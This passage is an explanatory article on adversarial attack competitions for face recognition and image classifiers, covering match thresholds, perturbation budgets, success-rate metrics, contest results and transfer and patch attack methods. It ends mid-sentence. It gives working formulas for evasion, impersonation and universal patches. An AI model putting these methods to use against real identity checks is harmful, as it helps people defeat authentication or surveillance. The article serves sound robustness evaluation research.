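# Attack competitions as a way to test the robustness of face recognition

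## How face recognition is attacked and how success is counted

Face recognition software compares photographs of faces and reports whether they show the same person. Airports and banks use it to check identities, phones to unlock, and surveillance systems to pick people out of a crowd. As with other image models, someone can make the software's neural networks give the wrong answer by changing a photograph in a calculated way, often without a human viewer noticing. Researchers call an image altered for this purpose an adversarial example.

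Several organisations run contests in making such images. *Artificial Intelligence Security Competition (AISC)* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes one that a group of Chinese institutions, including Tsinghua University, ran with separate tracks for face recognition, deepfakes and autonomous driving. Another face recognition track opened the same year with prizes of up to $9,000, according to *Hack facial recognition AI on the annual MLSec competition* by Adversa AI, a company that tests AI systems for security flaws. Entrants alter face images to make a model err, and the organisers rank the entrants by how well they succeed. The organisers want attacks strong enough to show how secure a model is, and they expect those attacks to help in building models that resist them. Whether a ranking can serve either aim depends on what counts as a success, which in turn depends on how the software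 compares two faces.

### From a photograph to a match

A deployed system first locates the face and estimates five landmarks (the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth). It then rotates and scales the picture so these points fall on a fixed template, and crops it. A neural network turns the crop, often only 112 by 112 pixels, into an embedding, a vector that represents the face. Training pulls embeddings of the same person together and pushes embeddings of different people apart.

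Write $f(x)$ for the embedding of an image $x$, scaled to length 1. The cosine similarity of two images is then a dot product:

$$s(x, y) = f(x) \cdot f(y)$$

The similarity score $s(x, y)$ equals 1 when the embeddings of the two images point in the same direction and is near 0 when they have little in common. Face verification decides whether two images show the same person. The system accepts the pair if $s(x, y) \ge \tau$, where $\tau$ is the match threshold. Face identification looks for a person's name by comparing their image with every enrolled image and returning the closest match.

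Some papers use squared Euclidean distance instead of cosine similarity, $s$. For vectors of length 1 that distance equals $2 - 2s$, so both measures give the same decisions once the threshold is converted. *RobFR* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2020), which presents a software library for testing face models against attacks, lists a distance threshold of 1.432 for the widely used ArcFace model, equivalent to a cosine similarity of 0.284.

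The operator sets the threshold separately from the network. They collect many pairs of unaltered photographs, each pair showing two different people, compute the similarity of each pair, and pick the value that only a chosen share of the pairs exceeds. That share is the false match rate. Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, did this with 500 photographs, which form 124,750 pairs, and a false match rate of 1%. A lower false match rate requires a higher threshold, which also rejects more genuine users.

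Studies differ widely in how they set the match threshold. Zhou, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, set each model's threshold to give a false match rate of 0.1% on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard collection of about 13,000 photographs. *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* (2026), a study of attacks by radio signal, reports results at false match rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5%, except for a commercial matcher whose software allows no rate above 0.1%. Yang and colleagues used the threshold that works best for each model under LFW's standard protocol, so the false match rate can differ between models.

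### Evasion and impersonation

An evasion attack, which many papers call dodging, alters an image so that the system no longer matches a person to their own enrolled photograph. It can help people who want to escape surveillance or keep the pictures they post from being indexed. An impersonation attack makes the system match a person to someone else, which a thief could use to get past a face login.

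Both are optimisation problems over the same quantity. Let $B(x)$ be the set of images that the rules allow an attacker to make out of $x$. Let $r$ be another photograph of the person in $x$, and $t$ a photograph of the person whom the attacker wants to pass for. The attacker looks for an altered image $x'$ that solves

$$\text{evasion:}\quad \min_{x' \in B(x)} s(x', r) \qquad\qquad \text{impersonation:}\quad \max_{x' \in B(x)} s(x', t)$$

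The attacker pushes the similarity as far as the rules permit. The threshold $\tau$ appears in neither line because it is used only to count successes.

Impersonation is usually harder than evasion, because the altered embedding has to land near one particular face, while for evasion it only has to land far enough from the original. Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues (2025) report the same pattern from their own contest in *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025*. When they used one attack method for both goals, evasion succeeded more often than impersonation against three of the four models that teams had entered. The exception was a model that performed badly even on unaltered faces.

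### What the attacker can see

In a white-box setting the attacker has the target model's internals and can compute a gradient: how much the similarity would change if each pixel value changed slightly. The basic iterative attack takes many small steps in the helpful direction and, after each one, pulls the image back inside the allowed set. For impersonation a step reads

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi_{B(x)}\big(x_k + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\, \nabla s(x_k, t)\big)$$

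where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ stands for the pulling back.

In a black-box setting, the attacker cannot inspect the target model, so they use either a query attack or a transfer attack. A query attack submits an image repeatedly, changing it each time based on the target's responses. A transfer attack runs the white-box procedure on a surrogate, a model the attacker can inspect, and then tries the resulting image on the target. The image often fools the target too, and much of the work in the competitions goes into making this happen more often.

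An attacker may also have partial knowledge of the target. *FACESEC*, by Tong, Chen and colleagues, distinguishes attackers who know nothing about the target, only its training data, only its network architecture, or both. It found that knowing the architecture helps a black-box attacker considerably more than knowing the training data. A competition that names its target's architecture therefore gives attackers substantial help, even if it keeps the trained model secret.

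### The perturbation budget

Without a limit on the alteration, an attacker could impersonate someone simply by submitting that person's photograph. The rules therefore set a limit, called the perturbation budget, which defines $B(x)$. Researchers and organisers measure this budget in several ways.

The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. Zhou and colleagues set a limit of 10 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, so an attacker could change every value, but by no more than 10. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of all squared changes, so an attacker limited by it can make large changes to a few values or small changes to many. The two norms can rank the same changes in opposite order. A colour image of 112 by 112 pixels holds 37,632 values. Shifting all of them by 10 gives an L-infinity norm of 10 and an L2 norm of about 1,940. Shifting a single value by 200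 gives an L2 norm of 200 and an L-infinity norm of 200, which is 20 times the limit Zhou and colleagues set.

An area limit lets the attacker change pixels inside one region as much as they like, but not outside it. Tong and colleagues write this limit as a mask, a grid of ones and zeros that multiplies the alteration. Their sticker attack covers about 20% of the face image. Such adversarial patches may be quite visible, and an attacker can often print and wear them.

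Structural similarity is a score that compares two images by local brightness, contrast and pattern. Identical images score 1, and a contest can set a minimum score for the altered image, as Adversa AI's did at 0.5. Unlike a norm, this score does not cap the change to any one pixel. Limits on structural similarity and on L-infinity therefore allow rather different images, and little can be inferred about the success rate under one from the success rate under the other.

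### Counting successes

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that make the model err in the intended way. Over $N$ image pairs, with $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equal to 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise,

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{evasion}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[s(x'_i, r_i) < \tau\big] \qquad \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{impersonation}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[s(x'_i, t_i) \ge \tau\big]$$

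Suppose an attacker's photograph has a similarity of 0.10 to that of the person they want to impersonate, and an alteration raises this to 0.35. At a threshold of 0.30, the system accepts the pair and the attack counts as a success. At 0.40, the system rejects the pair and the same image counts as a failure. A higher threshold makes evasion easier instead, so an alteration that lowers the similarity of a genuine pair from 0.70 to 0.35 fails at 0.30 and succeeds at 0.40.

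A gap of that size occurs in practice. For a network called MobileFace, Parlayıcı and colleagues calibrated thresholds to a false match rate of 1% and got 0.288 on aligned crops and 0.402 on whole photographs shrunk to the network's input size. The network scores whole photographs of different people as more similar because they share framing and background. Since 2021, many papers have copied one set of thresholds from each other, including 0.302 for MobileFace, whatever input they used. On whole photographs, that threshold accepts 5.4% of unaltered pairs of different people. When Parlayıcı and colleagues reran two published impersonation methods and replaced the copied thresholds with calibrated ones, the measured success rates on the same images fell from 30.2% to 14.1% and from 31.6% to 14.7%. The effect can be even larger at strict thresholds. In *Breaking High Confidence* (2026), a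 baseline impersonation attack that does reasonably well at moderate thresholds succeeds at most 0.60% of the time at a high-security one.

Each model has its own similarity scale, so raw similarity can't replace a count of successful attacks. *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026) tested one kind of adversarial patch on FaceNet and ResNet50. The patch raised the average similarity to the target from 18% to 48% on FaceNet, but only from 66% to 77% on ResNet50. Yet the attack success rate (ASR) was higher on ResNet50, at 54% compared with 27% on FaceNet.

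The formulas also leave some choices unstated. If the count includes every pair, as in Yang and colleagues' version, then at a false match rate of 1% about one in a hundred impersonation attempts succeeds even when the image is unaltered. Another choice is how to count an alteration that stops the detector from finding a face at all. Parlayıcı and colleagues count it as a successful evasion, which is reasonable because a system cannot match a face it has not found.

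An attack success rate (ASR) applies only to the perturbation budget at which it was measured. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) criticises it as a pointwise measure for this reason. Parlayıcı and colleagues ran a standard transfer attack for evasion at several L-infinity limits. It succeeded 3.2% of the time at a limit of 8, 59.6% at 16 and 96.3% at 32. Because the ASR depends on the budget, Yang and colleagues recommend plotting it against the budget, and they search for the smallest alteration that defeats each pair of face images.

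### Why evaluators want strong attacks

A model is robust on a pair if no allowed alteration makes it err. Robust accuracy, the share of such pairs, is therefore a claim about the worst image in $B(x)$, and $B(x)$ contains far too many images for anyone to try them all. An attack is a search through that set. When it succeeds, it has produced an image that settles the matter for that pair. When it fails, the pair may be safe or the search may have been poor. This gives an inequality that holds for any attack within the budget, on the same pairs and at the same threshold:

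$$\text{robust accuracy} \le 1 - \mathrm{ASR}$$

If an attack succeeds on 40% of pairs, robust accuracy is at most 60%. If it succeeds on only 2%, robust accuracy is at most 98% and could still be zero.

These limits varied widely when Zhou and colleagues ran nine transfer attacks, all computed on MobileFace, against several hidden models. The results below are for the weakest attack, the second strongest and their own method against a network called IR152, in its ordinary form and after adversarial training (training on adversarial examples so that the model learns to resist them). Each limit is 100% minus the ASR.

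| Attack | ASR, ordinary IR152 | Limit on robust accuracy | ASR, adversarially trained IR152 | Limit on robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIM | 5.3% | 94.7% | 2.5% | 97.5% |
| DI | 18.4% | 81.6% | 10.6% | 89.4% |
| DPA (their own) | 67.7% | 32.3% | 55.4% | 44.6% |

An evaluator who used only FIM would have called both networks nearly safe. The same two networks appear in every row. Even the limits in the last row may be far too high, because these attackers could not see the target.

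A white-box attack gives only an upper bound on robustness, because full access makes the search easier but the attack can still miss the worst alteration. Tong and colleagues describe black-box results as an upper bound and white-box results as a lower bound, which claims too much for the white-box results. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) goes further and judges the bounds that attacks produce to be often too loose to mean much.

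Carlini, Athalye and colleagues observed in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that other researchers quickly refute most papers that propose a defence, largely because defences are hard to evaluate. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) describes a partial check. The evaluator modifies the defended model so that it is certain to be vulnerable, then runs the same attack on it. If the attack fails on this version too, its failure on the original model is not evidence of robustness.

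Combining attacks also gives a tighter bound on a model's robustness. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, pointed out that evaluators tend to report the highest error rate that any one attack achieves, when they should take the worst result for each image and then average over the images. For example, if two attacks each succeed on a different 30 of the same 100 face pairs, the error rate is 60%, not the 30% that either attack gives alone.

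That is a good argument for competitions, where many people search at once. It also means that organisers could publish a more informative result than the winner's score. Taking the best result from any entrant on each pair would give a limit at least as tight as the winner's, and usually tighter.

### The parts of an attack competition

The *hidden target* is the system that entrants must fool. It includes the face detector, the alignment step, the network and the threshold, and entrants may know only some of these. Organisers sometimes open with an easier round. *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (2026) describes a contest on driving models rather than faces. Entrants first attacked a known model, and 21 teams advanced to a second phase, which tested whether attacks transferred to a black-box target.

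The *image pairs* determine which person must be matched to which other person, or who must avoid being matched to their own photograph. Adversa AI supplied photographs of ten people and asked entrants to make each person pass for each of the other nine, for 90 pairs in total. With only 90 pairs, each additional success raises the attack success rate (ASR) by more than a percentage point.

The *budget* comes from the options above, and it partly affects which skills competitors need to win. A tight L-infinity limit favors people who know how to make faint noise transfer, while a loose structural similarity limit allows visible editing.

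The *scoring rule* turns the results into one number per entrant. Adversa AI ranked entrants by confidence, the target model's score for the intended identity, rather than by attack success rate (ASR), and broke ties by structural similarity to the original photograph. Confidence and ASR can put entrants in a different order. For example, if the threshold is 0.40, an entrant who scores 0.90 on half the pairs and 0.10 on the rest has an average confidence of 0.50 but fools the system only half the time. An entrant who scores 0.45 on every pair has a lower average but fools the system every time.

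The *leaderboard* publishes the ranking, often while the contest is still running. If it returns a score after each submission, entrants can use it to run a slow query attack, keeping whatever changes raise the score. Organisers usually counter this by limiting submissions and using a separate final target. They may also set other conditions. The 2026 driving contest removed two teams from its final ranking, one of them for missing the technical report deadline. The top three teams in that contest's first phase finished within 0.68 points of each other, a margin that could be due as much to the choice of test images as to the attacks.

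## The general image contests that set the pattern, 2017 to 2021

Several contests on ordinary photographs preceded the face contests of 2022, and some of the same people took part in both. Yinpeng Dong of Tsinghua University was on the team that won both attack tracks of a large contest in 2017. He helped to organise two more in 2021 and is first author of the report on the 2022 Chinese competition with a face track.

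These earlier contests usually target a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard image collection. A non-targeted attack, the counterpart of evasion, succeeds if the network picks any wrong category. A targeted attack has to make the network pick one particular wrong category, much as impersonation has to make a face recognition system pick one particular person.

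### Every attack against every defence

Google Brain, then an AI research group at Google, ran the 2017 contest for NIPS, the machine learning conference now called NeurIPS. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) explain that the contest was held because independent teams with a reason to win give a better test than a researcher checking their own work. A researcher's new attack may beat a defence only because the researcher implemented the defence badly, and a failed attack does little to prove that a defence works.

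The contest had tracks for non-targeted attacks, targeted attacks and defences. Teams submitted programs rather than images. The organisers ran every attack on 5,000 secret photographs that no public dataset contained. Once all the attacks had finished, they ran every defence on all the resulting images, so no attack could query its targets. An attack had 500 seconds to process each batch of 100 photographs. For each batch, the organisers drew an L-infinity limit at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16, passed it to the attack, and clipped any image that exceeded it.

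A non-targeted attack $a$ scored

$$\frac{1}{|D|\,N}\sum_{d \in D}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[d(a(I_k)) \neq y_k\big]$$

where $I_k$ is one of the $N$ photographs, $y_k$ its correct category, and $D$ the set of defences that got through every image without crashing or running out of time. This is an attack success rate averaged over all the defences. For targeted attacks, the condition in brackets became $d(a(I_k)) = t_k$, with $t_k$ the category that the organisers had chosen.

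The final evaluation included 91 non-targeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences. Dong's team, TSAIL, won both attack tracks, scoring 78.2% for non-targeted attacks and 40.2% for targeted ones. The organisers' best baseline attacks scored 34.6% and 20.0%. TSAIL also won the defence track, with a network that removes noise before classification.

The non-targeted result was close. The published totals imply 525,000 attempts per attack (105 defences times 5,000 photographs), and TSAIL fooled the defences only 2,514 more times than the runner-up, Sangxia Huang of Sony Mobile. After the contest, the organisers also computed each attack's success rate against the defence that resisted it best. TSAIL's rate was 13.6% and Huang's was 34.1%. This was a good reason to prefer Huang's attack for use against a new model, but the official ranking did not reflect it. Every targeted attack scored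 zero by the same measure, because there was at least one defence that it never caused to pick the chosen category.

### Gradient steps, momentum and ensembles

TSAIL's method starts from an older one. Let $J(x, y)$ be the network's loss, a number that grows as the network gives the correct category $y$ less probability. (In a face attack the similarity score takes the place of $J$, with its sign flipped for evasion.) The fast gradient sign method moves every pixel value by the whole limit $\epsilon$ in one go, in whichever direction raises the loss:

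$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla J(x, y)$$

The basic iterative attack splits that move into $T$ steps of size $\alpha = \epsilon / T$. It works much better than the single step against the network it was computed on, but often worse against other networks. Dong, Liao and colleagues measured this in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) on 1,000 photographs with a limit of 16, using the Inception v3 network as the surrogate. The last column below is for a network trained with ensemble adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples computed on other networks to the training data.

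| Attack computed on Inception v3 | Success on Inception v3 | On Inception v4 | On adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 72.3% | 28.2% | 4.8% |
| Ten steps | 100.0% | 22.8% | 4.1% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 100.0% | 48.8% | 7.8% |

Momentum means that each step follows a running total of gradients instead of the latest gradient alone:

$$g_{k+1} = \mu\, g_k + \frac{\nabla J(x_k, y)}{\lVert \nabla J(x_k, y) \rVert_1} \qquad\qquad x_{k+1} = x_k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{k+1})$$

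The total starts at $g_0 = 0$. Dividing each gradient by $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$, the sum of its absolute values, keeps an unusually large one from dominating the total. The factor $\mu$ sets how much of the previous total carries over to the next step. At $\mu = 0$ the attack is the plain iterated one. Success on unseen networks peaked at about $\mu = 1$, where all past gradients count equally.

Take an image with three pixel values, (120, 80, 200), a limit of 16 and ten steps, so that $\alpha = 1.6$. Suppose the first gradient, after division, is (0.5, −0.3, 0.2). Both attacks move the image to (121.6, 78.4, 201.6). Now suppose the second gradient is (−0.02, −0.06, 0.02). Its absolute values sum to 0.10, so division gives (−0.2, −0.6, 0.2). With $\mu = 1$ the running total becomes

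$$g_2 = (0.5, -0.3, 0.2) + (-0.2, -0.6, 0.2) = (0.3, -0.9, 0.4)$$

The signs are plus, minus, plus, so the momentum attack moves to (123.2, 76.8, 203.2). The plain attack uses only the latest signs (minus, minus, plus) and ends at (120, 76.8, 203.2), with the first pixel back at its starting value.

Networks that learn the same task have similar boundaries between categories, but each also has small irregular regions around a photograph where it alone makes errors. An attack that always moves in the steepest direction easily gets stuck in one of these regions, and the image it finds there doesn't fool other networks. Momentum carries the attack past these regions, which would explain why it helps against networks the attacker has never seen. Consistent with this explanation, the plain attack became less successful on unseen networks as the number of steps rose from one to ten, while the momentum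 attack remained effective. Successive changes to the image also pointed in more similar directions with momentum.

Dong, Liao and colleagues also mention another explanation, which is that steadier steps alter the image more, as measured by the L2 norm. With $\alpha = \epsilon / T$, a pixel reaches the limit only if all $T$ steps push it the same way, so an attack that keeps reversing direction cannot change the pixel by the full amount. In the example, the plain attack has left the first pixel unchanged after two steps. Part of the gain from momentum may therefore come from using more of the permitted change.

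The other ingredient is an ensemble of surrogates. TSAIL averaged the logits of $K$ networks, which are the raw scores for each category before the network converts them into probabilities, and attacked the average as if it were a single network:

$$\ell(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, \ell_k(x), \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k = 1$$

An image that fools several networks is less likely to depend on a quirk of any one of them. With Inception v3 as the unseen target, the momentum attack succeeded 69.8% of the time using the best single surrogate and 87.9% using three together. Averaging the three surrogates' probabilities instead gave 83.3%, and averaging their losses gave 81.9%. That order may not be general, because FatFingers, which came third in the targeted track, found that losses worked better than probabilities for its own attacks. Dong, Liao and colleagues compare the procedure to training, where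 the surrogates act as training data, the altered image is what is fitted, and more data makes it generalise better.

Attacks built on ensembles also worked better against adversarially trained networks. Using six surrogates, the momentum attack fooled three such networks 37.6%, 40.3% and 23.3% of the time, about twice the rate of the plain iterated attack. However, two of the six surrogates had also been adversarially trained.

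A similar overlap affects the contest's own results. TSAIL's non-targeted entry attacked eight well-known networks, including the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2. The second-placed defence used the same network, with random resizing and padding added in front. Attackers could not see the defences, but they could still guess which networks many of them were built on. TSAIL openly relied on this in the targeted track. The team had seen no transfer of targeted attacks in its tests, so it attacked several commonly used networks directly. Defenders' reuse of those networks probably contributed a good deal to its 40.2% score.

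### Input diversity and translation invariance

Huang's entry applied small random changes of perspective to the image before computing each gradient. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, developed a related idea. At each step, with probability $p$, their attack resizes the image at random and pads it with zeros at random before computing the gradient:

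$$x_{k+1} = \Pi_{B(x)}\big(x_k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla J(T(x_k; p), y)\big)$$

$T$ is the random transformation. People who train image networks transform their training photographs in much the same way to stop the network from memorising them. Several members of this group had also worked on the defence that came second in 2017, and they were now using its technique for attack.

Input diversity and momentum work better together than separately. When images made to fool Inception v3 were tested on Inception v4, with each pixel value changed by at most 15, the plain iterated attack succeeded 14.8% of the time. Input diversity raised this to 35.5%, momentum to 36.6%, and both together to 63.9%. Xie and colleagues ran an enhanced version against the top defences and official baselines from the 2017 contest. Its average success rate was 73.0%, which was 6.6 percentage points higher than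 that of the contest's best attack from less than a year earlier.

Defended networks were still harder to fool. Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, traced this to where networks look. Ordinary networks tend to base their decision on similar parts of a photograph, whereas defended ones use different parts, so noise that suits the surrogate's regions misses the target's. Their remedy is to find one alteration that works on many slightly shifted copies of the image:

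$$\max_{x' \in B(x)} \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, J\big(T_{ij}(x'), y\big)$$

$T_{ij}$ shifts the image by $i$ pixels one way and $j$ the other, and $w_{ij}$ gives larger shifts less weight. With shifts of up to 10 pixels in each direction there are 21 × 21 = 441 copies, and computing a gradient for each would be slow. But an image network responds almost identically to an object that has moved by a few pixels, so the gradient at a shifted copy is nearly the gradient at the original. The attack can compute that one gradient, shift it 441 ways and add up the results. This amounts to blurring the gradient with a kernel $W$ made of the weights:

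$$\nabla \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, J\big(T_{ij}(x), y\big) \approx W * \nabla J(x, y)$$

The translation-invariant method adds one blur to each step of any gradient attack. Its strongest combination with other attack methods fooled eight defences an average of 82% of the time on 1,000 photographs from the 2017 contest. Input diversity and translation invariance should also work against face recognition, because a face system rotates, rescales and crops a photograph before passing it to the network.

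The next contest at the same conference put less emphasis on transfer. Its proposal, *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (2018), took the 2017 results as proof that ensemble adversarial training can hold off transfer attacks, and let attackers query the models instead. That reading was generous, because the organisers' own baseline defence in 2017, a network trained this way, classified 77.3% of all the attacked images correctly but only 1.9% under its worst attack. The new contest set no fixed limit on the size of the alterations. It ranked attacks by the median L2 size of their alterations over 200 images and the five best models, and the smallest won. According to *Guessing Smart* (2018), whose query attack came second in the targeted track, most of the winning attackers still used transfer from large adversarially trained ensembles.

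### The 2021 contest in white-box attacks

In 2021 Alibaba Security and Tsinghua University organised two contests alongside CVPR, a computer vision conference. The first, described in *Adversarial Attacks on ML Defense Models Competition* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2021), was meant to produce stronger white-box attacks, in which the attacker has access to the target. These were needed because incomplete evaluations had made it hard to tell which published defences were effective.

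All the targets were adversarially trained networks, because these behave the same way on every run and have usable gradients. In the first stage, teams attacked 15 known networks, 13 of them trained on CIFAR-10 (a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories) and two on ImageNet. The top 100 teams then attacked 15 secret networks, so they could not tune their code to particular defences, though their programs could still compute gradients on these networks while running. The top 20 attacked the same networks using 10,000 photographs from each collection. The L-infinity limit was 8 for CIFAR-10 and 4 for ImageNet.

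The score was the share of images that the networks misclassified, averaged over all 15 networks. It included images that a network gets wrong without any attack, often around a tenth of the images for defended CIFAR-10 networks. The rules also limited computing to an average of 100 gradient calculations and 200 predictions per image.

More than 1,600 teams entered, and the top six scored between 50.887% and 51.104%. Fifth and sixth place were 0.001 percentage points apart, or one or two images in 150,000. One of the teams, S3L, attributed the close scores to how the images varied in difficulty. In its tests, about half were easy to attack and about 40% were almost impossible, so the ranking depended on the remaining tenth, where an adversarial example exists but takes many steps to find.

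The winners therefore tried not to waste gradients. The first-placed team, green hand, restarted its attack 17 times per image, shrank the step size within each restart, and dropped images whose loss stayed low. S3L first attacked each image with twice the permitted limit and gave up on those where this failed. UM-SIAT, in second place, rescaled the loss, because the usual one can become so small that the computer rounds its gradient to zero. BorderLine, in fourth, published its results for each step. Standard projected gradient descent, the iterated attack from a random starting point, scored 46.18% in the first stage. Adding an already published method for choosing more varied starting points raised the score to 51.76%, about nine tenths of the total improvement. The team's other changes, including one it invented, raised it to 52.40%.

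Abandoning hopeless images makes sense under a quota. An evaluator with more time would keep working on them, since a longer search could still succeed on an image that has resisted 100 steps and so lower the estimate of robustness. S3L estimated its rate of wrongly discarded images at about one in 10,000, so the loss was probably small.

Another entry suggests that there was little room left for stronger attacks. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) compares its attack with AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks that many researchers use as the standard test. On five defended CIFAR-10 networks, the new attack needed about 11 times fewer predictions and about six times fewer gradient calculations. Measured robust accuracy was only 0.06 to 0.10 percentage points lower than with AutoAttack, so the improvement on these networks was mostly in speed.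 The organisers put the top five attacks from the contest into a public benchmark, where anyone could run them on a new defence.

### The 2021 contest without a pixel limit

The companion contest dropped the perturbation budget. Chen, Mao and colleagues (2021), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition*, argue that a real attacker has no reason to respect an L-infinity limit and will make visible changes if people can still recognise the object. The target networks were hidden, so the contest tested how well attacks developed on other models transferred to them. Alibaba's contest page, *CVPR-2021 AIC-VI*, lists it as part of the sixth round of the company's Security AI Challenger series, with $100,000 in prizes, five submissions a day and an hourly leaderboard. The organisers switched to three new target networks for the second stage, which lasted seven days, so each team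 had at most about 35 submissions for a query attack on them.

With no budget, the score had to keep entrants from submitting any picture they liked. In the first two stages it was

$$100 \times S_{\text{ASR}} \times S_{\text{FID}} \times S_{\text{LPIPS}}$$

$S_{\text{ASR}}$ is the attack success rate. $S_{\text{FID}}$ falls as the statistics of the submitted images, taken as a set, differ more from those of the originals. $S_{\text{LPIPS}}$ depends on the distance between each altered image and its own original, measured on features that a neural network extracts from both. It stays at 1 until that distance reaches 0.2 and falls to 0 at 0.7.

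In the final stage, the organisers ran the teams' code on 5,000 private photographs. Five annotators judged each image that fooled the target, voting on whether it still showed the same thing and grading its quality out of 5. An image scored its average grade divided by 5, or zero if its content had changed.

| Team | ASR, second stage | Machine score, second stage | Final human score |
|---|---|---|---|
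| AdvRandom | 82.8% | 74.9 | 2,210 |
| GoodAdv | 76.0% | 57.3 | 2,114 |
| DemiguiseWoo | 76.6% | 63.3 | 1,861 |
| Advers | 80.0% | 66.3 | 1,816 |
| fangzheng00 | 80.0% | 56.4 | 1,805 |

Human grading produced a different ranking from the scoring formula. GoodAdv had a lower machine score than Advers but beat it easily in the final. Advers fooled the final target on 95.5% of the photographs, but its total implies an average grade of only 1.9 per successful image. GoodAdv's total implies an average of at least 2.1, whatever its success rate was. AdvRandom won with an average of 2.85 and a success rate of roughly 78%. If the organisers had ranked entries by attack success rate alone, Advers would have finished well ahead of AdvRandom.

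Four of the top five teams built on the transfer methods of 2017 to 2019, and the winner limited how much each pixel could change even though the rules didn't require it. AdvRandom combined momentum, input diversity and translation invariance on an ensemble of eight networks. It raised the L-infinity limit step by step from 4 towards 64 until eight other networks, set aside as a check, gave the correct category a probability below 1%, so each photograph got about the smallest alteration likely to transfer. Advers left momentum out because it made the noise easier to see, and averaged gradients over several random transformations instead. The exception, GoodAdv, altered the image's frequencies and put most of the change into fine detail, where people notice it least.

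## The face recognition track of the 2022 Artificial Intelligence Security Competition

Four Chinese institutions organised the 2022 competition: the Zhongguancun Laboratory in Beijing, the China Industrial Control Systems Cyber Emergency Response Team, Tsinghua University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and the AI security company RealAI. The competition had three tracks, including face recognition, and was part of the larger Zhongguancun International Frontier Technology Innovation Competition.

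Dong and colleagues say the competition as a whole aimed to accelerate research on AI security. The abstract of their technical report mentions each track's rules and the top teams' solutions, but does not give a patch limit, scoring formula or result, or define a stable attack. If a stable attack is one whose success rate holds up across repeated runs, face pairs, target models and image processing, organisers would have to test for each of these separately.

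The following details are tentative because they come from an AI-generated summary of the report by Dong and colleagues, on a website of the German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC. According to the summary, face recognition entrants made adversarial patches, and the data came from LFW. Entrants in the driving track made patches to fool object detectors in videos from the CARLA driving simulator, while the leading deepfake entries were methods for detecting fakes and tracing their origin. The summary also lists MobileFaceNet, GhostNet, ArcFace, PartialFC, CosFace, MagFace and AdaFace for the face track, without separating the targets from the entrants' surrogates. MobileFaceNet and GhostNet are network architectures and the others are training methods, so two of the names could describe one network.

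If the track did use LFW, its test was digital, because entrants would have added their patches to stored photographs. Patches matter mainly because people can wear them, and a good score in a digital contest doesn't show whether a patch would still work after being printed and captured by a camera.

### Pasting a patch into a photograph

*SAP-DIFF* distinguishes patches from global perturbations, which change pixel values across the whole face. Someone in front of a camera can wear printed glasses but cannot shift every pixel of their image by a few units.

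The attacker first fixes the mask $M$, with ones where the patch goes and zeros elsewhere. With $x$ the attacker's photograph, $p$ the patch and $\odot$ multiplication pixel by pixel, the altered image is

$$x' = (1 - M) \odot x + M \odot p$$

The patch replaces what was underneath it. To impersonate the person in photograph $t$, the attacker starts from a grey or random patch and repeats the step

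$$p_{k+1} = \mathrm{clip}\big(p_k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(M \odot \nabla s(x'_k, t))\big)$$

where $s$ is the similarity score, $\alpha$ the step size, and the clip keeps every value between 0 and 255. This is the iterated attack from the image contests with a different allowed set. The mask discards the gradient outside the patch, and inside it no limit applies except the range of possible colours.

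For example, a patch of 40 by 20 pixels covers 6.4% of a 112 by 112 crop and holds 2,400 values. Changing each of those values by 128 gives an L2 norm of about 6,270, more than three times the norm of shifting every value in the crop by 10.

*Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) points out that this procedure needs a new patch for every pair of attacker and victim, which makes it costly. In a contest with 90 pairs, an entrant would run it 90 times. The alternative is a universal patch, which the attacker optimises on photographs of many wearers at once:

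$$\max_p\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s\big((1-M)\odot x_i + M \odot p,\ t\big)$$

A single patch that has to work on $N$ different faces usually works less well on any one of them. When a contest scores each pair separately, entrants have no reason to accept that loss unless computing time is short. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* also mentions a universal patch with a different aim, which stops face detectors from finding a face.

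### Several surrogates at once

An attacker who cannot see the target can optimise the patch on an ensemble of surrogates, as the winners of the 2017 image contest did. That team averaged the logits of its networks, which was possible because all the networks scored the same 1,000 categories in the same order. Embeddings do not line up in this way. The first number in one network's embedding has nothing to do with the first number in another's, so averaging the two vectors would be meaningless. The attacker compares the faces within each network and averages the resulting similarities:

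$$\max_p\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k(x', t)$$

This average has a weakness, because each network has its own similarity scale and its own match threshold. Consider two patches tested on three surrogates:

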